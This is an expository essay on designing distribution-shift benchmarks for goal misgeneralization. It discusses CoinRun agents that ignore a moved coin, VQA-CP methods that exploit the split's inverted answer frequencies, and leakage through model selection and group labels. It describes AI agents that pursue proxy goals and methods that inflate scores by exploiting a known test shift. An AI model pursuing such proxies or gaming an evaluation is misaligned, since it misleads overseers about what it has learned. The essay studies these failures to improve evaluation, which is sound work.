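# Designing distribution-shift safety benchmarks that resist methods built for the known shift

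## What a misgeneralization benchmark measures and what changes when its shift is public

A misgeneralization benchmark tests what a machine-learning system has learned to pursue. Developers train the system under one set of conditions, and the benchmark scores it under others where the intended goal and some other goal no longer call for the same behaviour. AI safety researchers build these tests because a system can score perfectly throughout training while pursuing something its developers never wanted, and ordinary evaluation will not show this.

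Ordinary evaluation misses the problem because it tests a system on the same kind of data it was trained on. The situations a system meets in training, and how often each occurs, form its *training distribution*. Developers usually hold a random sample of this data out of training and score the system on it, so the test distribution matches the training distribution. A rule that works on one will then work on the other, even if it isn't the rule the developers intended. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of testing or use.

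*Misgeneralization* occurs when a model's good behaviour in training extends to new conditions in an unintended way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that two settings of a neural network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. One of their examples is an image classifier that other researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies, with snow in every wolf picture. The classifier labelled any picture with snow as a wolf. Snow was a *proxy*, which is a feature or goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it under the shift.

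### The moved coin

The standard example of a proxy in AI safety comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent in CoinRun starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Only the coin brings reward. A program builds every level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

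Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of the game with the coin in its usual place. They then changed only the coin's position, testing the agent on levels where the coin was at a random, reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to run into it.

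The 2022 version of the paper, with Lauro Langosco as first author, examined more closely what goal the agent had learned. The agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The team then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic placed the highest value just in front of the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's proxy slightly better than the more obvious "reach the end of the level". Moving the coin shows that the agent learned a proxy, but identifying that proxy took a second experiment.

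Two later groups repeated the test, and their results show how easily its score misleads. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent collected almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) present a method they describe as solving the problem. They first trained a standard agent and ran it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude script that only ever moves or jumps to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The benchmark's zero point is therefore somewhere near 55 per cent, and a score is hard to interpret without a reference policy like this script.

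The example has lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain the phenomenon to policymakers.

### Capability failures and wrong goals

A system can score low under a shift because its skills broke down in the new conditions, which is a *capability failure*, or because it kept its skills but used them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal, which is *goal misgeneralization*. Both can occur in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare moving the coin with changing the contrast of the agent's input images, and they class the result of the contrast change as a capability failure.

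Shah and colleagues describe two failures of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, whereas doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. Safety researchers single out goal misgeneralization because an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, while incompetence puts some limit on the damage.

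Goal misgeneralization also differs from exploiting a badly written reward. In CoinRun, the reward was correct throughout training because the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward once conditions change, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate precisely than the examples suggest. Koch and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, their method gave the goal explanation a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. They define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed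 behaviour that earns low reward, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, they never formally define what counts as low. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would bring the skill out. An agent that runs past a moved coin because it cannot make the jump would fail that condition, and its low score would not be evidence about its goal.

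A benchmark should therefore count the two failures separately, since a single success rate merges them. In one of their CoinRun experiments, Koch and colleagues counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin.

### How strongly a shift separates goal from proxy

A training set may contain no situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy, or a few, or many. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes this in a definition with two numbers. The definition first classifies individual levels, given a true goal and a proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. An ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing because an agent that reaches the right-hand end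 also gets the coin. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a set amount C.

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a change from a training distribution in which a share α of the levels is distinguishing to a deployment distribution in which a larger share β is, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1. The original CoinRun experiment had α = 0, so no training level gave the agent any reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end.

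A small α is dangerous even when it is not zero. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is optimal for the proxy everywhere. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average shortfall in training is at most α. Real training stops at some distance ε from the optimum, so it can settle on a policy that pursues the proxy whenever α ≤ ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can lose more than βC in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but whether it happens depends on the inductive biases.

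In two of their three maze tasks, agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized unless at least about 10 per cent of those levels were distinguishing. In the third task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues had earlier placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of CoinRun training levels, and found that agents skipped the coin less often as the share rose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret this as showing that 2 per cent prevents the failure in CoinRun. These thresholds vary tenfold between similar-looking games, so it would be unwise to assume that any of them holds in a new setting.

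In the definition, α and β refer to one goal and one proxy, which is important for benchmark design. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right" but not from "touch anything yellow", so an agent with that last goal would get a perfect score on the moved-coin test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two goals require the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. A benchmark with one shift resolves only one such ambiguity.

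Koch and colleagues tested the yellow-object case by training another agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offering it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys and test levels had the reverse, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Each game needed a different shift to reveal the proxy the agent had learned.

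It is also hard to predict from one case which proxy an agent will follow in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, and tested each on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. The agents' preferences were orderly enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairings. But shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what the gem experiment would suggest.

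### Three terms in the gap

The moved coin is the benchmark's own shift, *s\**. It stands for a wide range of changes, the *population of shifts*, under which a system should keep to its intended goal. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by assuming a probability distribution over all the environments a system might face and treating both training and test environments as draws from it. A system then has a score on each environment and an average score over the distribution.

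The distance between a published score and what happens in practice splits into three parts:

reported score − performance in the world
= (reported score − true score on *s\**)
+ (true score on *s\** − average score over the population)
+ (population average − performance in the world)

The true score on *s\** is what the system would get on unlimited fresh test items with the same shift. The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds for any values. It is useful because each bracket has different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

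| Quantity | Score (invented) | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score on the benchmark | 92% | |
| True score on *s\** | 90% | 2 points |
| Average over the population of shifts | 74% | 16 points |
| Performance in the world | 65% | 9 points |

The first 2 points of the 27-point total gap come from the particular test items. Some of that may be luck, and some may be *overfitting to the sample*, where a score is too high because developers tuned their choices to these items. Luck is the smaller concern on a large benchmark. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a 95 per cent margin of error of at most plus or minus one percentage point for a test set of 10,000 images.

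The next 16 points are the difference between the method's score on the benchmark's shift, *s\**, and its score on the other shifts the benchmark is meant to represent. Part of this gap may exist because *s\** is easier than most shifts. The rest is *overfitting to the shift*, where the method scores higher on *s\** than on other shifts because its developers built it for *s\**. Separating the two requires a comparison with methods whose developers did not know about *s\**. If those methods also score 16 points higher on *s\** than on other shifts, the gap comes from *s\** being easier.

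The last 9 points arise because the population is a guess about the world. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, whose inputs depend on users' choices, the interface's design and the model's own earlier replies. Specifying a probability distribution over such inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it.

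This way of splitting the gap has precedents. Recht and colleagues divided the difference between scores on an old and a new test set into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a generalization gap. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) separates inferences from a benchmark score to fresh data of the same kind, to other benchmarks, and to the task in general. Each of these three inferences needs its own evidence, and if one fails, the conclusion can fail too. They closely match the three terms above, except that the last inference concerns the task as a concept, while the last term concerns actual use.

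The population of shifts is the weakest part of the model. It cannot include every conceivable change, because no method could cope with all of them. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) argues that generalization is impossible without some assumption about the test conditions. Benchmark designers therefore have to state which changes they mean their shift to represent, and reasonable people may disagree about the list. The average can also hide failures on some shifts. A population average of 74 per cent could come from a system that scores 90 on four fifths of the shifts and 10 on the rest, which for many uses would be worse than scoring 74 on every shift. Eastwood and colleagues object to averages for this reason and prefer to measure the level of error a system stays below on a chosen large share of environments.

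### What publication does to the second term

A *known shift* is a train-test difference that is publicly described, even if the test items are secret. CoinRun's shift is known because anyone can read that the coin moves. Suppose the maintainers of such a benchmark keep its test levels perfectly secret and reveal only final scores, and those rarely. The first term then stays small because developers cannot tune anything to levels they have never seen. The levels therefore remain independent of the method, which is the first condition Freiesleben and Zezulka list for trusting a test score as an estimate.

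The second term depends on a different kind of independence, between the method and *s\**. If developers fix their method without knowing *s\**, and *s\** is a random draw from the population, then the expected true score on *s\** equals the population average. The second term may be large for any single draw, but it averages to zero across draws. If developers know *s\** while they are still designing the method, they keep the ideas that help with *s\** and drop those that do not, so the true score on *s\** tends to exceed the population average.

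They need no test items to do this. A developer who reads that the coin moves can generate any number of levels with moved coins, and so raise α for this one proxy from zero to whatever share is enough. Little variation is needed, since Shah and colleagues found that agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In the invented example, the agent's 90 per cent on fresh moved-coin levels reflects a real skill, and a check with new levels would confirm it. But the extra training does not cover yellow stars or surplus keys, and the population average may hardly have moved.

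Adding secret levels does not help either. Going from 1,000 levels to 100,000 makes the estimate of the true score on *s\** more precise, but the benchmark still samples only one shift from the population.

Training can raise a model's score under the conditions it covers while destroying performance under conditions it leaves out, with no loss of underlying ability. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show this with an artificial case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small language model to imitate two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only then raised accuracy on A from 40 to 63 per cent and reduced accuracy on B from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions under the two labels were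 identical. With six labels, training on any three produced a model that refused the other three. The researchers planted this behaviour and do not expect natural failures to look quite like it.

Designers of real benchmarks choose *s\** to make current methods fail rather than drawing it at random, and Koch and colleagues moved the coin for this reason. On the day of release the second term is therefore probably negative for ordinary methods, and the benchmark makes them look worse than they would across the population. As developers work on the published shift, the term rises towards zero and may become positive. A score of 90 per cent from an agent whose developers had never heard of the moved coin would be strong evidence about its goals. The same score five years later, from a method designed around moved coins, is much weaker evidence. The method might still fix a common cause of misgeneralization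 and raise the average over all shifts, but checking this requires a score on at least one shift the developers did not have in mind, because the reported score covers only *s\**.

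## How methods come to exploit a known shift

A developer who knows a benchmark's shift can use that knowledge to shape the training objective, choose which of many trained models to report, or decide which extra labels or data to collect. Most of these uses overfit the method to the shift rather than to the test sample.

### VQA-CP and its inverted answers

The best-documented case is VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering. A model receives a photograph and a question about it, and usually picks its answer from a list of a thousand or more. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models often ignored the photograph, overwhelmingly answering "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. Such guesses score well when training and test questions come from the same pool, because the same answers are common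 in both.

Agrawal and colleagues built a split in which the guesses would fail. They pooled the training and validation questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white". If the dog was black, its question went into a different group. A greedy procedure then assigned whole groups to training or test, so no pairing of question type and answer appears in both. However, 99 per cent of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions. In another version, made from an older dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test.

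Every existing model tested did much worse on the new split. The accuracy of the winner of a 2016 visual question answering competition fell from 59.71 to 36.33 per cent, and that of a model given only the question fell from 43.01 to 15.95 per cent.

The shift is a reasonable test for one proxy, giving the usual answer to a type of question. But the procedure also left a regularity that anyone could work out from the published description. Because it puts each group entirely in training or entirely in test, answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

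### Three practices in VQA-CP research

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined eleven methods for VQA-CP, including some of Teney's own, and found three practices that undermined the benchmark.

Most methods relied on the known construction of the split. Several trained an auxiliary model that received only the question, and used it to steer the main model away from answers that the question alone would suggest. One used the same question-type labels that Agrawal and colleagues had used to build the split. The model they published alongside VQA-CP was itself an early example of this approach, since it deletes the question-type words before the question reaches the component that processes the image.

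In Teney and colleagues' formulation, a model for this task should estimate P(A | Q, V), the probability of an answer A given the question Q and the image V. In VQA-CP, an item's split S (training or test) depends on its question type T and its answer. A method that exploits this dependence in effect learns P(A | Q, V, T, S). The dependence on S comes from how Agrawal and colleagues assembled the dataset and exists nowhere else.

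Nearly all groups also selected their models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set (data for tuning a method before the final test). This risks ordinary overfitting to the sample. It also means that a developer who keeps whichever settings score highest on the test will tend to keep settings that invert the answers, even without ever having thought about inversion.

The remaining practice, retraining the model before measuring its accuracy under the training conditions, hid the damage. Developers reported this accuracy because a model that has learned to use the image should still do well under those conditions. But they retrained the model on VQA v2 first, so the two published accuracies came from differently trained models. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that require different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally likely. A method that inverts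 the training answers does little harm when trained on such balanced data.

### What random answers can score

To show how much a method could gain from knowing how the test set was built, Teney and colleagues built baselines with no practical use. One counts how often each answer occurs with each of 65 question types in training, then draws answers at random, weighted by the reciprocals of those counts. It ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question.

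Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of the training answers for some question type are "yes" and 10 per cent are "no". The reciprocals, 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, are in the ratio 1 to 9, so the method answers "no" nine times out of ten. If 90 per cent of the test answers are "no", it is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. Drawing answers from the training distribution would be right in only 18 per cent.

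The actual scores on VQA-CP are close to this. The first four columns below give accuracy on the shifted test, and the last gives the same model's accuracy on questions held out from the training data.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | All, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Random answers, training distribution | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
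| Random answers, inverted distribution | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Standard model, top answer removed | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| Standard model, random-image penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |
| Best published score in each column | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 | 52.01 | 62.4 |

Answers drawn at random from the inverted distribution beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. They fail completely on the "other" questions, which have too many plausible answers for random guessing to work. Another baseline trains a standard model and then rules out its top-ranked answer, which nearly doubles its accuracy on yes/no questions.

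The random-image penalty is closer to the published methods. It pairs each training question with an unrelated image and trains the model to give the correct answer a low score, because the image doesn't support it. With a heavy penalty, overall accuracy rose from 38.82 to 55.37 per cent, above the best published result. Almost none of this gain came from the "other" questions, where accuracy changed by a quarter of a point. Accuracy under the training conditions fell by 10.5 points. The usual check, which retrains the model on VQA v2, would have shown a fall of only 2.7 points.

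Part of the effect may still be a real improvement. When Teney and colleagues trained on the "other" questions alone with a lighter penalty, test accuracy rose from 45.96 to 47.95 per cent, and accuracy under the training conditions fell by about as much. They recommend that future work report results on these questions separately and test the same model under both conditions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, still presents VQA-CP as the test of robustness to this kind of bias.

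### Exploiting a shift by accident

Developers can exploit a shift without meaning to. Two methods for VQA-CP, HINT and SCR, trained models to base their answers on the parts of each image that people had marked as relevant. Both improved on the standard model by eight to ten points, and the natural explanation was that the models now used the image properly.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation by replacing the annotations. HINT scored 48.2 per cent and SCR 49.1 with the proper annotations, and 48.0 and 49.2 with annotations that pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. Random annotations gave similar results. When they dropped the annotations and instead added a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the model is right or wrong, the model scored 48.9 per cent.

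All these variants also lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84.0 per cent for the standard model to between about 70 and 78 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by weakening the model's tendency to give the usual answers. On a test where those answers are wrong, almost any disturbance that does this will improve accuracy. The experiment is a good template for other benchmarks because it removes the supposed cause of an improvement and checks whether the improvement disappears.

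Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tried to remove the regularity. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, keeps the training distribution unchanged and tests on questions whose answers are rare for their group, so there is no artificial inversion to exploit. They made nine such test sets, each aimed at a different proxy. They also oppose selecting models on validation data with the same shift as the test, arguing that in real use nobody knows anything about the shift until it arrives.

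### Choosing which model to report

Model selection can carry knowledge of the shift into a method whose design contains none. Every method has *hyperparameters*, settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. Developers train many versions with different settings and keep one. On an ordinary benchmark they keep the version that does best on held-out training data, but this can go wrong under a shift. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains that the proxy still predicts the answer in such data, so versions that rely on the proxy score well on it and then fail the test.

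*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the choice of selection rule matters. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. A method trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms with 20 random hyperparameter settings each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

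On average across datasets, no algorithm beat plain training by more than about a point under any selection rule. But on Colored MNIST, whether plain training or invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored higher depended on the rule. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models using held-out training data, plain training scored 52.0 per cent and IRM 51.8. When they used data from the test domain, plain training scored 58.5 and IRM 70.2.

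They limited this access to 20 queries per algorithm, one per setting, and did not let algorithms use the test domain to decide when to stop training. Choosing one setting out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. Because they selected settings on one part of the test domain's data and scored on another, IRM's 18-point jump cannot come from overfitting to the particular test items. It shows how much a few bits about the *shift* can help when a method has a setting that happens to control reliance on the proxy. On the datasets of natural images, the same access helped little.

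*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that selection on the test domain also distorts comparisons, because methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more to adjust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider such selection a valid way to run a benchmark. They ask researchers to label these results clearly and state how they limited access to the test domain, and they regard a method without its own selection rule as unfinished. This rightly makes selection the responsibility of whoever proposes the method, but it does not specify which rule to use. Of the two permissible rules they tried, selection on held-out training data gave better results, but no algorithm clearly outperformed plain training under it.

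### Labels for the groups that a shift will test

Some methods learn about the shift from labels that identify the proxy. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, most of them against the matching background. The training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land, so about 5 per cent of the training images distinguish the bird from the background. The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

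A developer with labels for the backgrounds can sample the four groups equally often in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that this raises worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 85.8 per cent. The labels identify the feature that the model should stop using, and they would not help with a proxy that nobody had labelled.

Other methods are meant to give the same benefit without group labels. One of them, JTT ("just train twice"), retrains a model with extra weight on the examples that an earlier version got wrong. But its developers tuned it on validation data with group labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares published results for JTT and similar methods when tuned for worst-group accuracy and when tuned for average accuracy, which needs no group labels. On Waterbirds, JTT drops from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent, and another method,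 LfF, from 78.0 to 44.1. Much of what these methods seemed to achieve without group labels therefore depended on group labels used in tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes treating such tuning as selection on the test domain whenever a method is presented as not needing the labels.

Kumar's own method uses no group labels at any stage. It blurs each training image, treats the image as a likely exception if the model's prediction changes, and rebalances the training set to reach a worst-group accuracy of 80.8 per cent. This design, too, may reflect some knowledge of the shift. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it probably obscures the bird while leaving a background of water or forest recognizable. Kumar tested one dataset, with one random seed and one blur strength, so it is unclear whether the idea would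 work for a proxy that consists of fine detail.

In language models, the label can be an instruction given during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained to rate the sentiment of reviews on data where every review that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance had a high rating. The test data reversed this relation. Telling the model during training to rely on ambiance, then omitting that instruction at test time, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false relation. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the technique needs someone who already knows what the proxy is.

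### Unlabelled data from the test conditions

A developer who doesn't know the proxy may still have examples from the new conditions, without the correct answers, and these can be enough to reveal how the proxy differs from the intended feature. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) states the assumption this requires: the proxy and the intended feature predict different answers for some of the unlabelled examples. If they don't, the data contain no evidence against the proxy.

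Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, but the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data must be statistically independent. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn the animal and the other the background. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right. On a version of Waterbirds whose training data has no exceptions to the link between bird and background, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, while an ordinary pair of models reached 34.8 per cent.

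Requiring independence assumes that the two features are independent in the new data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the proxy agrees with the correct answer. DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, which is when the two features are independent. A rival method, D-BAT, trains its second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example, and it did best when the proxy was always wrong. Away from its best point, each method lost up to 30 percentage points. A developer who knows how often the proxy is right in a benchmark's unlabelled data can therefore pick the method that suits it without seeing any labels for that data.

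HappyFaces, a benchmark from the British start-up Aligned AI, shows how hard it is to rule out methods that exploit a known shift. Its labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". In some of its unlabelled images, the word and the expression conflict, and the share of these is the *mix rate*. Entrants must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Aligned AI kept a test set secret.

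When the company announced the benchmark online, a commenter asked what would stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the text. The organizers replied that they would ask people not to, because cropping would use the entrants' own knowledge of what the features are. The secret test set does not prevent cropping. Another commenter sketched a solution that sorts the images into four clusters, which also depends on knowing that there are two features with two values each.

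The organizers also drew on the known set-up in their own entries. Alongside their general method, they reported a variant tuned for low mix rates, where DivDis does poorly. This exploits the known shift far less than cropping does, and low mix rates are a sensible target because conflicting examples may be scarce in practice. But it shows that "no knowledge of the shift" is a matter of degree, and that a rule against cropping excludes only the most obvious case.

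### ACE and the claim to have solved CoinRun

The same company applied its approach to the moved coin and, in the resulting paper, presented its method as a solution to goal misgeneralization. Its agent uses a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Armstrong and colleagues first trained the agent on ordinary levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. It headed mostly to the right and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each level.

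ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin, which gave ACE one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen reward function.

On 50,000 other levels, it got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent and 55.50 per cent for the right-moving script. A version without the human choice, which pursued both candidates at once, got the coin 65.42 per cent of the time. So about half of the improvement over the standard agent depended on the one-bit human choice.

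The result is evidence of a change in what the agent pursues. In at least one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the experiment supports only the weakest of the several things "solved" could mean.

It could mean that the agent now does as well on moved-coin levels as any agent can. Showing this would require a ceiling, such as the score of an agent trained with the true reward on those levels, but the paper compares only the two ACE agents, the standard agent and the script. The paper also gives only one success rate, so readers cannot tell whether the agent skipped the coin or died on the way in the other 28 per cent of levels.

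ACE's result could mean that it overcomes the proxy better than other methods do, but the standard agent is a poor comparison for testing this because it had no access to the new levels. A fairer test would give other methods the same 50 levels, the same human choice and the same extra training. Koch and colleagues' experiments suggest that access can matter a lot, since including a few per cent of moved-coin levels in ordinary training, with rewards, fixed much of the problem.

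The most ambitious reading is that an agent can keep pursuing the intended goal in a situation unlike any in its training. ACE did not attempt this. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many levels, and that the company wanted a system to find the right goal the first time it meets unfamiliar data. Kahn adds that a self-driving car would need this ability when it meets a pedestrian outside a crossing.

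Armstrong and colleagues call generalization in one test environment "a good start". A second environment would be especially informative because ACE uses two candidate goals and CoinRun's shift separates two goals. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from training more than two diverse models, so adding candidates may not be enough to cover further goals.

### When it is legitimate to use knowledge of the shift

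Engineers are supposed to know where their systems will be used. A bridge designer who ignored the local winds to demonstrate a general method would be doing the job badly. A commenter on HappyFaces argued that built-in knowledge of the features is cheating in a benchmark for general ability, but that a company buying a safety product should want it to contain as much relevant knowledge as possible. Aligned AI agreed, and described its method as an addition to the work of engineers who know their field.

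The argument holds when the known shift is the one that will occur in deployment. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on images of tumours from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled training data. DivDis used unlabelled images in training and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 for the best of five other methods that also had access to unlabelled images. A hospital that plans to install such a system can collect unlabelled images beforehand, so the method uses only what its users would have. The new hospital is then the only shift that matters, so the score on *s\** is the quantity of interest and the second term of the gap is zero by definition.

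Even then, the benchmark's shift has to resemble the real one. The shift in VQA-CP does not, because no user of a visual question-answering system will reverse the frequencies of all the answers. A developer who knows about the reversal has learned only how researchers assembled the dataset, which has no engineering value.

The argument also fails when the known shift represents other shifts that nobody can specify yet. This is usually the case in research on goal misgeneralization, where a developer who uses the knowledge that the coin has moved relies on information that won't be available when the next proxy appears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly consider it off-limits to rotate training images for a benchmark of rotated digits, where the researchers created the shift and know what will generalize. They think using prior knowledge is sensible for shifts that arise naturally, but add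 that nobody can test a method's assumptions about the new conditions in advance.

Any result therefore raises the question of whether its developers would have had the same information about the shift their system will actually face. For background labels on Waterbirds, the answer depends on the application, since a wildlife survey could obtain them but a developer worried about unknown proxies could not. For ACE, it depends on whether a system can safely explore 50 new situations and consult a person before it has to act. Readers cannot judge this from a published score unless the developers also list everything they knew about the test conditions, including what they used only for tuning.

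Knowing a varied enough set of shifts may also help with unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text on examples of many different false correlations, then tested them on types of correlation left out of training. Accuracy on these new types rose as the share of such examples in the training data increased. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell, which suggests that the models had relied on some of the same shortcuts there. Training against known proxies is thus a reasonable strategy despite this drop, and the evidence for it comes from the held-out types.

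## Whether gains on one shift carry over to others

Researchers can measure overfitting to a shift by scoring the same methods on the known shift and on a new one that is equally hard for ordinary models. Most such measurements come from image classification, where a few lines of code can create a new shift. They concern classifiers' accuracy and provide little direct evidence about agents' goals.

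### Training images that resemble the test

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, tests whether image classifiers can recognize objects in damaged pictures. It applies 15 *corruptions*, each at five levels of severity, to test images from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a dataset of smaller images.

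Many successful methods for ImageNet-C use *data augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of images. Developers usually leave the 15 test corruptions out of their augmentations so that the test stays unfamiliar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is too weak. They trained models with several kinds of augmentation, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Models trained with geometric changes did much better than a model trained on clean images, while colour changes gave no benefit. The geometric augmentations sometimes overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks a lot like blur.

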